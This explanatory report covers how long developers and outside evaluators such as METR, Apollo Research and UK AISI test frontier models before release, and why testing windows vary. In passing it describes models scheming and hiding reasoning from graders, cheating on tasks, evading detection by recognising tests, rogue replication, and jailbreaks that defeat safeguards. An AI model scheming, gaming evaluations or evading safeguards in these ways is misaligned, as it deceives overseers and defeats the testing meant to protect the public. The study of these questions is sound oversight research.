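# How long in-house and external evaluators test frontier AI models before release

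## Who tests a frontier model before release, and how testing time is counted

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Before a company releases such a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and outside organisations often test it too, with the company's permission. Staff can start while the model is in training, but outsiders have to wait for the company to give them a copy. Until recently, they often got only the finished model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

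In-house and external testing times are hard to compare because "two weeks of testing" can mean the time a tester had access, the days on which tests ran, the hours people worked, or the time they spent on the version that the public received.

### In-house teams and external evaluators

The in-house team consists of the developer's employees, and its results feed directly into the decision to release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on these results: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. OpenAI runs its most serious tests under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes in-house tests of laboratory biology, hacking and AI research. For some of these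 tests, OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of the model that answers any request, so that refusals would not hide its knowledge. Some tests are designed to take a long time, such as MLE-bench, built by OpenAI staff, in which the model gets 24 hours to work on a data-science competition, or 100 hours in some experiments.

Five outside bodies come up again and again in developers' documents.

METR, a research nonprofit, tests whether a model could do serious damage by acting on its own. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says it watches for AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and for "rogue replication", where an AI system acquires and defends the resources it needs to run without human control. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about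 2 hours 15 minutes, with a margin of error from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Apollo ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5 across more than 180 simulated environments and found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for the earlier model o3.

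SecureBio tests models for biological risk by measuring their knowledge of viruses, skill at fixing failed experiments, and ability to design genetic material. It ran each of its GPT-5 evaluations ten times and had access to both the helpful-only and ordinary versions of the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has the widest remit. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it examines chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, autonomous action, and the strength of a developer's safeguards. Its staff found a jailbreak for GPT-5 (a way around the safeguards) that defeated every layer of OpenAI's protection.

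The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security. It tested GPT-5's safeguards and its cyber, biological and chemical abilities. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, for what appears to be the same body.

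Developers mostly give them all access voluntarily. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms. Together, these agreements brought every major US developer into government testing before release but did not require any of them to take part.

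Private evaluators work under contract. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and it offers them payment that does not depend on the results. METR accepts access and free use of the models but refuses payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR warned readers of the Codex-Max report that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that they should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

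Outside evaluators can test a model without the developer's permission once it is public, as METR did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but they need permission to test it before release. The developer decides when to give them access and when to launch, so it also decides how long they have to test.

### The stages of an evaluation

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and releases the final one. Evaluators often start on an earlier checkpoint because the final one does not exist yet.

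Evaluators can do much of the set-up before they receive a model. Citing time pressure, UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments in advance and even drafts the report, a practice it calls "preregistration". Once the model arrives, evaluators still have to connect it to the testing software, including the scaffold, which is the code around a model that lets it act as an agent with tools, memory and repeated steps.

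The scaffold can greatly change a result. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's own scaffold, but estimated it at below one hour with Codex, the scaffold OpenAI had made for its coding products. The two sets of tasks were not identical because METR's infrastructure did not allow a clean comparison in the time available.

Evaluators then do first runs and debugging. Someone has to read the records to tell whether a failure reflects the model's limits or comes from a faulty connection, a broken task or an ambiguous instruction. When METR reviewed failed runs by hand, it identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

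Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities. UK AISI lists the usual methods as rewording prompts, adjusting settings, further training on similar tasks, breaking the safeguards, and improving the scaffold. Preregistration helps little here because the best prompts depend on the model, and evaluators can look for them only once they have access. Elicitation also has no natural end. OpenAI calls its GPT-5 results a lower bound, since more prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability.

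Evaluators rerun tests whenever elicitation finds a better set-up or the developer supplies a new checkpoint. They then have to check what the scores mean. METR used an automated monitor to check 385 Codex-Max runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, so a team without time for this check would have published an estimate more than a third too high.

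The last step is the report, which the developer usually summarizes in the system card, the document it publishes at release to describe a model's tests and safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the possible contents of a system card, including which versions outsiders tested and when. Many of the public testing dates come from such entries.

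Testing time depends on how thorough the tests are. UK AISI sorted its work into three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, with manual elicitation and some expert probing, take one to two weeks for the testing alone. The deepest tier, which can include studies of how much a model helps real people with a task, takes several weeks. These figures date from the institute's early period and describe an ideal it was still working towards.

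METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how the stages can overlap in practice. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model's training. It received a second checkpoint on the 7th and the most important answers on the 10th, and learned on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th.

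### Four measures of time

The access window is the calendar time from an evaluator's first access until access ends or the developer releases the model. It is the time span most often reported in system cards and evaluators' logs, and it is nearly always the longest.

Active testing time is the part of that window when the evaluator was running tests, measured in working days. It excludes time spent waiting for credentials, answers or a replacement checkpoint.

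Staff hours measure labour, which can differ several times over between efforts of similar length. During the GPT-5 tests, the research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours in one week attacking the safeguards. In a separate exercise, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours over ten days, almost five times as much labour. OpenAI's total for outside attackers and experts was more than 5,000 hours from over 400 people, or some twelve hours each. Staff hours also leave out automated testing. Microsoft's team ran nearly a million automated conversations with the model, far more than its 70 or so experts could have typed.

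Only the time spent on the final checkpoint tests the model that people will use. METR describes a two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its results for the final checkpoint all date from after the bug notice of 12 November, two days before the draft. The earlier work was still useful, for example in helping METR find broken tasks, but much less than two weeks of testing provided direct evidence about the released model.

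A statement such as "the evaluator had access seven days before launch" does not imply seven days of evaluation, as miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model researched the published dates in this compilation, and miclchen spot-checked them.

As a hypothetical example, if access begins on a Monday and the model launches the following Monday, evaluators have five weekdays. If connecting the model takes one day and writing up the results in time for the developer to read them takes another, three days remain for testing. If a new checkpoint then arrives on Wednesday evening, only one of those days is spent on the released model. CAISI's one-week window on Claude Opus 4.5 similarly included, in Anthropic's words, "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Testing isn't strictly limited to weekdays, since staff can work through a weekend and automated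 tests can run overnight. Even so, seven days is at the low end of the range UK AISI allowed for its lightest tier from start to finish.

### A worked example: METR and GPT-5

GPT-5 is a good practice case for counting testing time because three dates are public. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August.

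| From 10 July 2025 to | Calendar days | Weekdays, leaving out 10 July | Weekdays, counting both end dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary results, 1 August | 22 | 16 | 17 |
| Release, 7 August | 28 | 20 | 21 |

The weekday columns are easy to mix up. Counting the first day gives 21 weekdays to release and 17 to the results, while leaving it out gives 20 and 16. Someone who reports 20 and 17 has combined the two methods. One day hardly matters over a month, but it is a fifth of the working time in a one-week window.

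The access window was therefore at most 28 days. As miclchen notes, it is unclear whether METR could still use the model up to release. OpenAI says the work spanned three weeks, which fits the 22 days to the preliminary results. Active testing may have taken less time, since the three weeks include any days spent waiting. There were only three full working days between the preliminary results and the day of release.

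The three dates don't show how many people worked on the evaluation, or how much of it covered the final checkpoint. The labels on SecureBio's results, "July 13" for the ordinary model and "July 26" for the helpful-only one, are a clue to the second. If those are the checkpoint dates, the copy METR received on 10 July was older than both, and SecureBio had the helpful-only version for at most twelve days before release.

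This was generous by 2025 standards. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that increased access, along with better methods, made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

METR had a reservation about measuring up to the release date, because the dangers it tests for can arise before launch, through theft of the model or internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems). It told OpenAI that if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when its access began.

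## The argument that developers can test for longer and therefore better

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, while OpenAI's own staff could test the model as soon as there was anything to test. That head start suggests an argument for relying on developers' own safety assessments:

1. In-house teams can start during training, so they have more time than external evaluators.
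2. More time leads to better-supported conclusions.
3. So in-house conclusions are better supported than external ones.
4. So self-assessment should carry the most weight in judging whether a model is safe.

The claims about time are factual. They support the conclusion about in-house results only if in-house teams are at least as good as outsiders in everything besides time, including skill, access and willingness to look for problems. Giving self-assessment the most weight also requires developers to publish what they find. Even then, a company can have excellent evidence for a conclusion while outsiders have little reason to believe the published version.

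| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house teams have more time | Dated records of many more working days of in-house tests, including tests on the final checkpoint | Records showing that in-house teams also do most of their safety testing in a rush before launch |
| More time gives better-supported conclusions | One team's results on one model keep changing as weeks go by, and experience after release bears out the later results | Results settle within days, or the extra weeks only repeat the same tests |
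| In-house conclusions are better supported | In-house teams had already found the serious problems that outsiders report | Outsiders with short windows find serious problems that in-house teams missed |
| Self-assessment should carry the most weight | Later checks of internal records match what developers published | Developers left out or played down bad results |

### What insiders know

Some of the best support for the argument comes from Apollo Research, which rejects its conclusion. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for outsiders to examine how developers train their models, which Apollo intends to do itself. Yet Apollo concedes that developers have more context and expertise on their own training runs "than 3rd parties can feasibly build up". It also doubts that outsiders could justify their involvement by catching training faults, because developers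 already have every reason to look for faults that make a model less capable and are better at finding them.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* described this trade-off in 2021, before today's frontier models. The paper covers tests that compare a system's performance across groups of people. It warned that outside parties might lack the resources to be as comprehensive as the development team, but noted that their results may be more credible and that they may see disparities the team overlooks.

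Starting early can also give a tester a different kind of evidence, which is probably the best reason to value the head start. Apollo gives the example of a scheming model, which can escape detection in the final checkpoint if it does nothing alarming while its developer can catch it and testers do not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier in training, one of these conditions may not yet hold. A checkpoint might reason openly about pleasing its graders in order to protect a goal, and later training might remove that reasoning from view but leave the goal in place. Someone testing checkpoints during training could catch this, while someone with only the final model might miss it however many weeks they had. This advantage is plausible, but Apollo says it is very uncertain about whether scheming is easier to detect during training,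 and that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in practice.

Apollo concludes that outsiders should get in earlier. It proposes three depths of access:

- In checkpoint tests, the evaluator studies intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests and send back the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd.
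- In data inspections, the evaluator looks at the training examples, the reward signals and the model's recorded attempts at its training tasks.
- In process reviews, the developer shares a log of what its staff noticed during training and what they changed in response.

Despite its concession, Apollo argues that detecting scheming takes skills that product development does not. An outside group can gather those skills and spread the cost over several developers, though Apollo admits this works only if several take part. Part of this expertise does not exist yet, because developers hesitate to open their training runs to evaluators without a proven method, and evaluators cannot develop one without seeing training runs. Apollo suggests starting with access to old runs, or to the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

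Apollo also has the impression that developers' alignment work during model development is "already very rushed and resource-constrained". If that's right, developers may do little safety testing even when they have a model for months. But Apollo is an outsider, and its impression doesn't show how many days any particular team spent testing.

### What extra weeks buy

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how more time improves testing, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, standard attacks and public benchmarks, and often find only the obvious weaknesses. These evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun failed tests. With at least 20 working days, a figure from the European Union's code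 of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators can do these things and repeat tests often enough for reliable statistics. That should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

This account is based on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts rather than on an experiment. It also assumes constant staffing, so that a longer window means more hours of expert work. Doubling the team for one week might achieve some of the same gains, but extra people cannot speed up a 24-hour test.

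Repeating a test more times lets a tester rule out rarer misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *q* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000. This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test. If any of these assumptions fails, running the same tests for another month does not help.

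Testers can sometimes find a flaw far more quickly than they could rule one out. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. More days on the earlier configuration would not have shown whether the final one worked. The case also counts against the claim that in-house conclusions are better supported, since OpenAI's staff had surely spent more than six hours on those safeguards. But it is only one case, and it doesn't include the flaws that staff found and fixed beforehand.

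The length of the access window also doesn't reflect work that evaluators did before it opened. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that an expert invited to attack a model might spend about ten hours on it, whereas a specialist group might bring a set of tests that took some 10,000 hours to develop, or about five years of one person's work. The group can run much of that set in a week.

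More time can even make in-house conclusions less reliable. Suppose that staff notice suspicious reasoning in a checkpoint, add training examples with nicer reasoning, and test again. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to pass the test, and a clean result no longer means much. Apollo wants process reviews for this reason, and adds that developers have an incentive to play down how often they have repeated this cycle. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) similarly argues that a developer can easily get a high score on almost any evaluation by training on its questions. An external evaluator who keeps some tests secret has an advantage here, regardless of how much time they have.

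### Who sets the outside window

The main objection to the argument is that the developer decides how long external evaluators get. If a developer tests a model for 60 working days and gives an evaluator five, the developer has twelve times as long. If it gave the evaluator 20 days, it would have only three times as long, although neither side had become better at testing.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies control the terms of outside evaluation and sometimes demand "razor-thin" turnaround times. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also choose who gets access and in what form.

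Recent history suggests that much of the difference in testing time results from policy. When Stein-Perlman surveyed the major labs in 2024, he found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. His entries for OpenAI and Anthropic both read "Currently nothing". The only recent sharing he knew of was by Google DeepMind, which had given outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, access to Gemini models but had not let them train the models further. Outside evaluators therefore had no time with most models before release. By July 2026, Apollo described third-party testing before release as largely standard practice.

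An evaluator that had five days has less evidence than it could have had with more time, whoever set the limit. The objection does not change this, but it undermines the conclusion that people should therefore rely on the developer. If they did, a developer could give its own assessment more weight simply by cutting the time it allowed everyone else. The head start also need not be limited to employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that outsiders with access like an employee's can "watch models take shape in training".

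Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes short testing windows to evaluators' dependence on developers. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," he told the news site Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he calls short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks "downstream of this problem". An evaluator who refuses a five-day window may get no access, and one who complains publicly may lose future access.

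This fits the accounts of some testers, who told Axios they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks, and often had to share one connection with a usage cap. It explains the cost of benchmarks less well. Another evaluator told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw for a harder hacking test can cost $50,000 to $100,000 because governments bid for the same flaws, and voluntary access does not set that price. Dependence also explains only why evaluators accept a short window, not why a developer would want one.

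### Developers' reasons for short windows

Developers worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely a model is to choose each possible next word. An evaluator could use them to work out details such as the model's size. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and details of safeguards could help attackers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, also count training methods and data, and the trained model itself, as secrets.

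Charnock and colleagues answer with precautions from other industries: keep the model on the developer's servers, limit each evaluator's access to what the job requires, close accounts automatically and use non-disclosure agreements. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a sentence, such as a design trick. Limits on how much data can leave the developer's machines protect bulk secrets, but a short window does little to protect a one-sentence secret, which can leak on the first day. A longer window does give news of an unreleased product more time to get out, and technical controls won't remove that risk.

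Outside testing also takes up staff time. Anthropic said that its early work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support". Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, to reduce negotiation, and a single liaison to coordinate the work. These measures mostly reduce the work of setting up, which a developer has to do for a one-week test as well as a four-week one. Charnock and colleagues accept that someone still has to oversee the additional weeks.

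Delay is a harder problem. Tests on a finished model happen between the end of training and the launch, so each extra day may push back the release. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between delay and assurance. They suggest that a developer that cannot spare the time could partly make up for it by giving evaluators deeper access. With log-probabilities, for example, an evaluator can see how likely a model is to pick each answer to a multiple-choice question, instead of asking the question hundreds of times. But they also warn that one kind of access does not replace another, and that evaluators need time to use the access they get. Apollo proposes testing checkpoints while training continues, which it expects would not slow releases at all.

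Finally, the model may change during the test. Charnock and colleagues concede that after 20 working days the evaluators' copy may differ too much from the version the public receives. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving every version a unique label that reveals nothing else about it. The label would let evaluators tell whether their results apply to the released model and prevent a developer from quietly swapping versions, but it would not remove any differences between the tested and released versions.

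This last reason also weakens the developers' own case. If a month-old checkpoint is too different for an outsider's results to count, then in-house tests on even older checkpoints count for less too. A developer can reply that its staff repeat the tests on each new checkpoint. In that case, the results for the final checkpoint matter most, and the relevant head start is only the time between that checkpoint and release, plus whatever the staff learned earlier.

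### When a longer test is less credible

Whether a test is adequate depends on more than its length. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only black-box access, so they can send prompts and read the replies but cannot look inside the model. Some risks also lie outside the model. An evaluator could test the final checkpoint for a year without learning whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where its staff use the model, which is one of the things Apollo Research thinks outsiders should examine.

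An evaluator's independence can matter more than a large advantage in testing time. Suppose a long in-house test misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time, and a short outside test misses it 30% of the time. Suppose also that when the in-house team finds the danger, the published assessment omits it or explains it away with probability *s*. The chance that a dangerous model gets a reassuring in-house report is then 0.1 + 0.9*s*. If *s* is 50%, that chance is 55%, nearly twice the outsider's 30%. The two reports are equally trustworthy when *s* is about 22%, and above that the shorter outside test is the better guide.

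The example assumes that the outsider reports everything it finds and that both sides clear every safe model. If Chan is right about the need to stay on good terms with a company, outsiders may soften their reports too, which would raise the break-even point.

The value of *s* need not reflect dishonesty. *Data-Centric Governance* warns that companies rushing to capture a market will press their evaluation teams to approve products too early, and argues that outside testing protects developers from deluding themselves. Apollo expects staff to face pressure to conclude that a failure was easy to diagnose and fix. But a company that hides a danger risks lawsuits and lost customers if the model later does harm. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) calls developers' published self-evaluations transparent and often sophisticated, but compares relying on them to letting companies audit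 their own accounts.

External evaluators are not fully independent either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that frontier evaluations are expensive and often depend on privileged access. Kalkar and colleagues see a conflict of interest when the developer pays the evaluator. Even METR, which refuses payment, depends on companies for access.

Giving outsiders more time and access doesn't automatically produce evidence that the public can check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR then had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where material was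 missing, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

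## Dates published for external testers, model by model

Developers and evaluators publish how long external testers get inconsistently, but usable figures are public for at least 15 external evaluations of models released between September 2024 and September 2026. The shortest took three days and the longest took 23. The median was seven days, including five weekdays.

### Where the dates come from

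Most of these figures appear in miclchen's AI-researched compilation, which includes only models with a publicly reported duration, specific or approximate. Its entries are starting points that need checking.

Primary sources support several of the compilation's entries. METR's own log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports the "two weeks" listed there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms that SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives METR's work as 15 days. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is second-hand but consistent. In Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's report, METR writes that it received an earlier checkpoint a week before release, and miclchen quotes a figure of seven days from OpenAI's card. The entries for the o1 models and for Anthropic's Claude models rest on miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

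OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a later figure, three days for Apollo Research.

Some release dates come from METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its publications, because METR often publishes on launch day. Even a developer's own dates can be wrong. For example, the web version of OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released those models.

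The published durations also count days in two different ways. METR had access to o1-mini from 28 August to 9 September 2024, which miclchen counts as 12 days, excluding the first day. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which miclchen counts as 8 days, including the first day. The table counts both the first and last days wherever both dates are public, so o1-mini comes to 13 days, o1-preview goes from 6 to 7, and METR's 22 days with GPT-5 become 23. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the table uses the day METR sent OpenAI its preliminary findings as the end of testing. A dash means that no date is available.

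| Model | Evaluator | First access | End of testing | Release | Calendar days | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 28 Aug 2024 | 9 Sep 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 13 | 9 | miclchen |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 Sep 2024 | 9 Sep 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 7 | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | Feb 2025 | about 7 | about 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | about 20 Feb 2025 | – | 27 Feb 2025 | 7 | 5 | miclchen, Longterm Wiki |
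| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | 16 Apr 2025 | 15 (METR: three weeks) | 10 to 15 | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 Jul 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 23 | 17 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 Sep 2025 | – | 29 Sep 2025 | under 7 | 5 at most | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | – | – | 29 Sep 2025 | under 7 | 5 at most | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 Nov 2025 | 14 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 11 | 9 | METR |
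| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 Nov 2025 | 20 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 8 | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | – | 24 Nov 2025 | 7 | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | – | 5 Feb 2026 | 3 to 5 | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | – | 5 Feb 2026 | 7 | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan 2026 | – | 5 Feb 2026 | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 Apr 2026 | 9 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 8 | 6 | OpenAI |
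| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | – | – | 3 Sep 2026 | 3 | 3 at most | OpenAI |

The table is not a census of frontier models. For 2026 it covers one release by Anthropic and two by OpenAI.

Two rows need caution. METR wrote that most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place "in a single week", but it published that report on 4 April 2025, so the week may have fallen partly or wholly after the February launch. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. That left at most nine weekdays up to and including launch day, and according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that. Nobody has published the actual figure, so the Opus 4.6 row is not among the 15.

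Despite these doubts, the median stays at seven days if one drops Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counts o3 as 21 days instead of 15, or adds Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 with any plausible duration.

### Time between testing and launch

Nine rows have a date for first access. In those, the evaluator got the model between 7 and 28 days before release, with a median of 12 days. Evaluators did not always spend all of that time testing.

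Six rows also have a date for the end of testing, which came between 3 and 14 days before release. This gap gives the evaluator time to write up the results and the developer time to read them and perhaps fix something. METR stopped testing the o1 models on Monday 9 September 2024 and published on Thursday, the day of the launch, which left only three days. It seems to have had even less time with GPT-4.5, because it received the checkpoint a week before release and had to fit both the tests and the report into that week to publish on release day.

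GPT-5.5 is the exception. SecureBio tested it for only eight days, starting three weeks before launch and finishing two weeks before it. A late start doesn't explain the short evaluation, since SecureBio would have had 22 days if it had continued until launch, nearly as long as METR had with GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't explain the end date. SecureBio may have finished its planned tests, or the checkpoints may have become too outdated to be worth testing further. The second explanation has some support, because the versions SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to rerun its evaluations on the released model.

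UK AISI had at most a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. It received an early snapshot on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. Anthropic, as quoted by miclchen, described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

An evaluator in SecureBio's position might gain two weeks without delaying the launch, as long as the developer kept supplying current checkpoints. UK AISI could have gained time with Sonnet 4.5 only if Anthropic had shared a snapshot earlier or launched later.

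### Longer periods with looser dates

Outsiders were involved for much longer in some earlier releases. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. For GPT-4o, it gave outside testers a series of snapshots from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the model launched on 13 May and ending about six weeks after.

The gap between these figures and METR's one week with GPT-4.5 is poor evidence of a collapse in outside testing, because the figures measure different things. The GPT-4 figure starts with recruitment, and OpenAI has not said when the recruits could first use the model. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole programme, in which one expert might have spent an afternoon on the model and another might have spent weeks. METR's figures each cover one organisation's work on one model. Counting everyone who tested GPT-5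 would also give a longer period than METR's 23 days.

Google DeepMind says it gave external groups access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The phrase suggests more than the median week of access, all of it black-box, but is too vague to convert to a number. Microsoft's team also spent "several weeks" attacking multiple checkpoints of GPT-5, but miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly independent.

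### Fifteen days or three weeks with o3

OpenAI wrote that METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days". METR wrote that it did the work "over only three weeks". Neither has publicly explained the difference, which is six days if both figures are in calendar time.

The simplest way to reconcile the figures is that OpenAI was counting working days, since three weeks contain 15. "Spanned" would be an odd word for that, though, because it usually includes weekends.

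METR may instead have been rounding up, since any 15 consecutive days fall into three calendar weeks. It has rounded this way at least once. It said its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took place over two weeks, but its log covers 11 days, from a Tuesday to the Friday of the next week. For GPT-5, however, "three weeks" literally meant the 22 days between first access and preliminary results, so METR's past wording doesn't show which it meant here.

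A third possibility is that OpenAI and METR measured different things. OpenAI's 15 days refer to METR's work on "earlier checkpoints", while METR's three weeks refer to all the work in its report, which could include preparation, analysis and writing. OpenAI says in the same card that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it doesn't say how long METR spent on each.

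Working days or different scopes seem more likely explanations than rounding, but this is a guess. The difference matters little for the ranking, because either 15 or 21 days makes this the second-longest evaluation in the table. It does suggest that readers should not expect much precision from these figures, since the two parties to one evaluation, writing at the same time, gave figures that differ by up to 40%.

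### Evaluators, developers and years compared

| Group | Evaluations with a duration | Range in calendar days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 7 | 7 to 23 | 11 |
| All other evaluators | 8 | 3 to 8 | just under 7 |
| OpenAI models | 8 | 3 to 23 | 9.5 |
| Anthropic models | 7 | 3 to 8 | 7 |
| Released in 2024 | 2 | 7 to 13 | 10 |
| Released in 2025 | 9 | under 7 to 23 | 7 |
| Released in 2026 | 4 | 3 to 8 | 5 to 6 |

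METR had at least 11 days for four of its seven evaluations, while no other evaluator in the table had more than eight. The kind of test may explain some of this difference. METR gives models long software tasks and then reads through the failures, which takes longer than asking a fixed set of questions. But it had only a week for the other three evaluations, which involved similar work.

Excluding METR's evaluations, the published testing times for OpenAI and Anthropic are similar. OpenAI's two remaining rows are eight days for SecureBio and three for Apollo, and Anthropic's six range from three working days to eight days. OpenAI's times look longer overall because METR accounts for six of its eight rows, but only one of Anthropic's seven. METR's one evaluation of an Anthropic model took about a week, at the bottom of its range with OpenAI, but a single case is too little evidence for a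 conclusion. Google DeepMind can't be compared because its only entry is "a number of weeks".

The apparent decline over time has a similar flaw. The median falls from ten days in 2024 to five or six in 2026, but METR did both of the 2024 evaluations and none of the 2026 ones. Without METR, the testing windows in 2025 were under a week for two evaluations, seven days for one and eight days for another. In 2026 they were three days, three working days, seven days and eight days, so only the shortest windows got shorter.

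It is better to follow the same pair of organisations from one model to the next:

- METR had OpenAI's models for 13 and 7 days in September 2024, 7 in February 2025, 15 in April, 23 in August and 11 in November.
- UK AISI had Anthropic's models for under a week in September 2025, 8 days in November and 3 working days in early 2026.
- CAISI had a one-week window with Anthropic's models both times.

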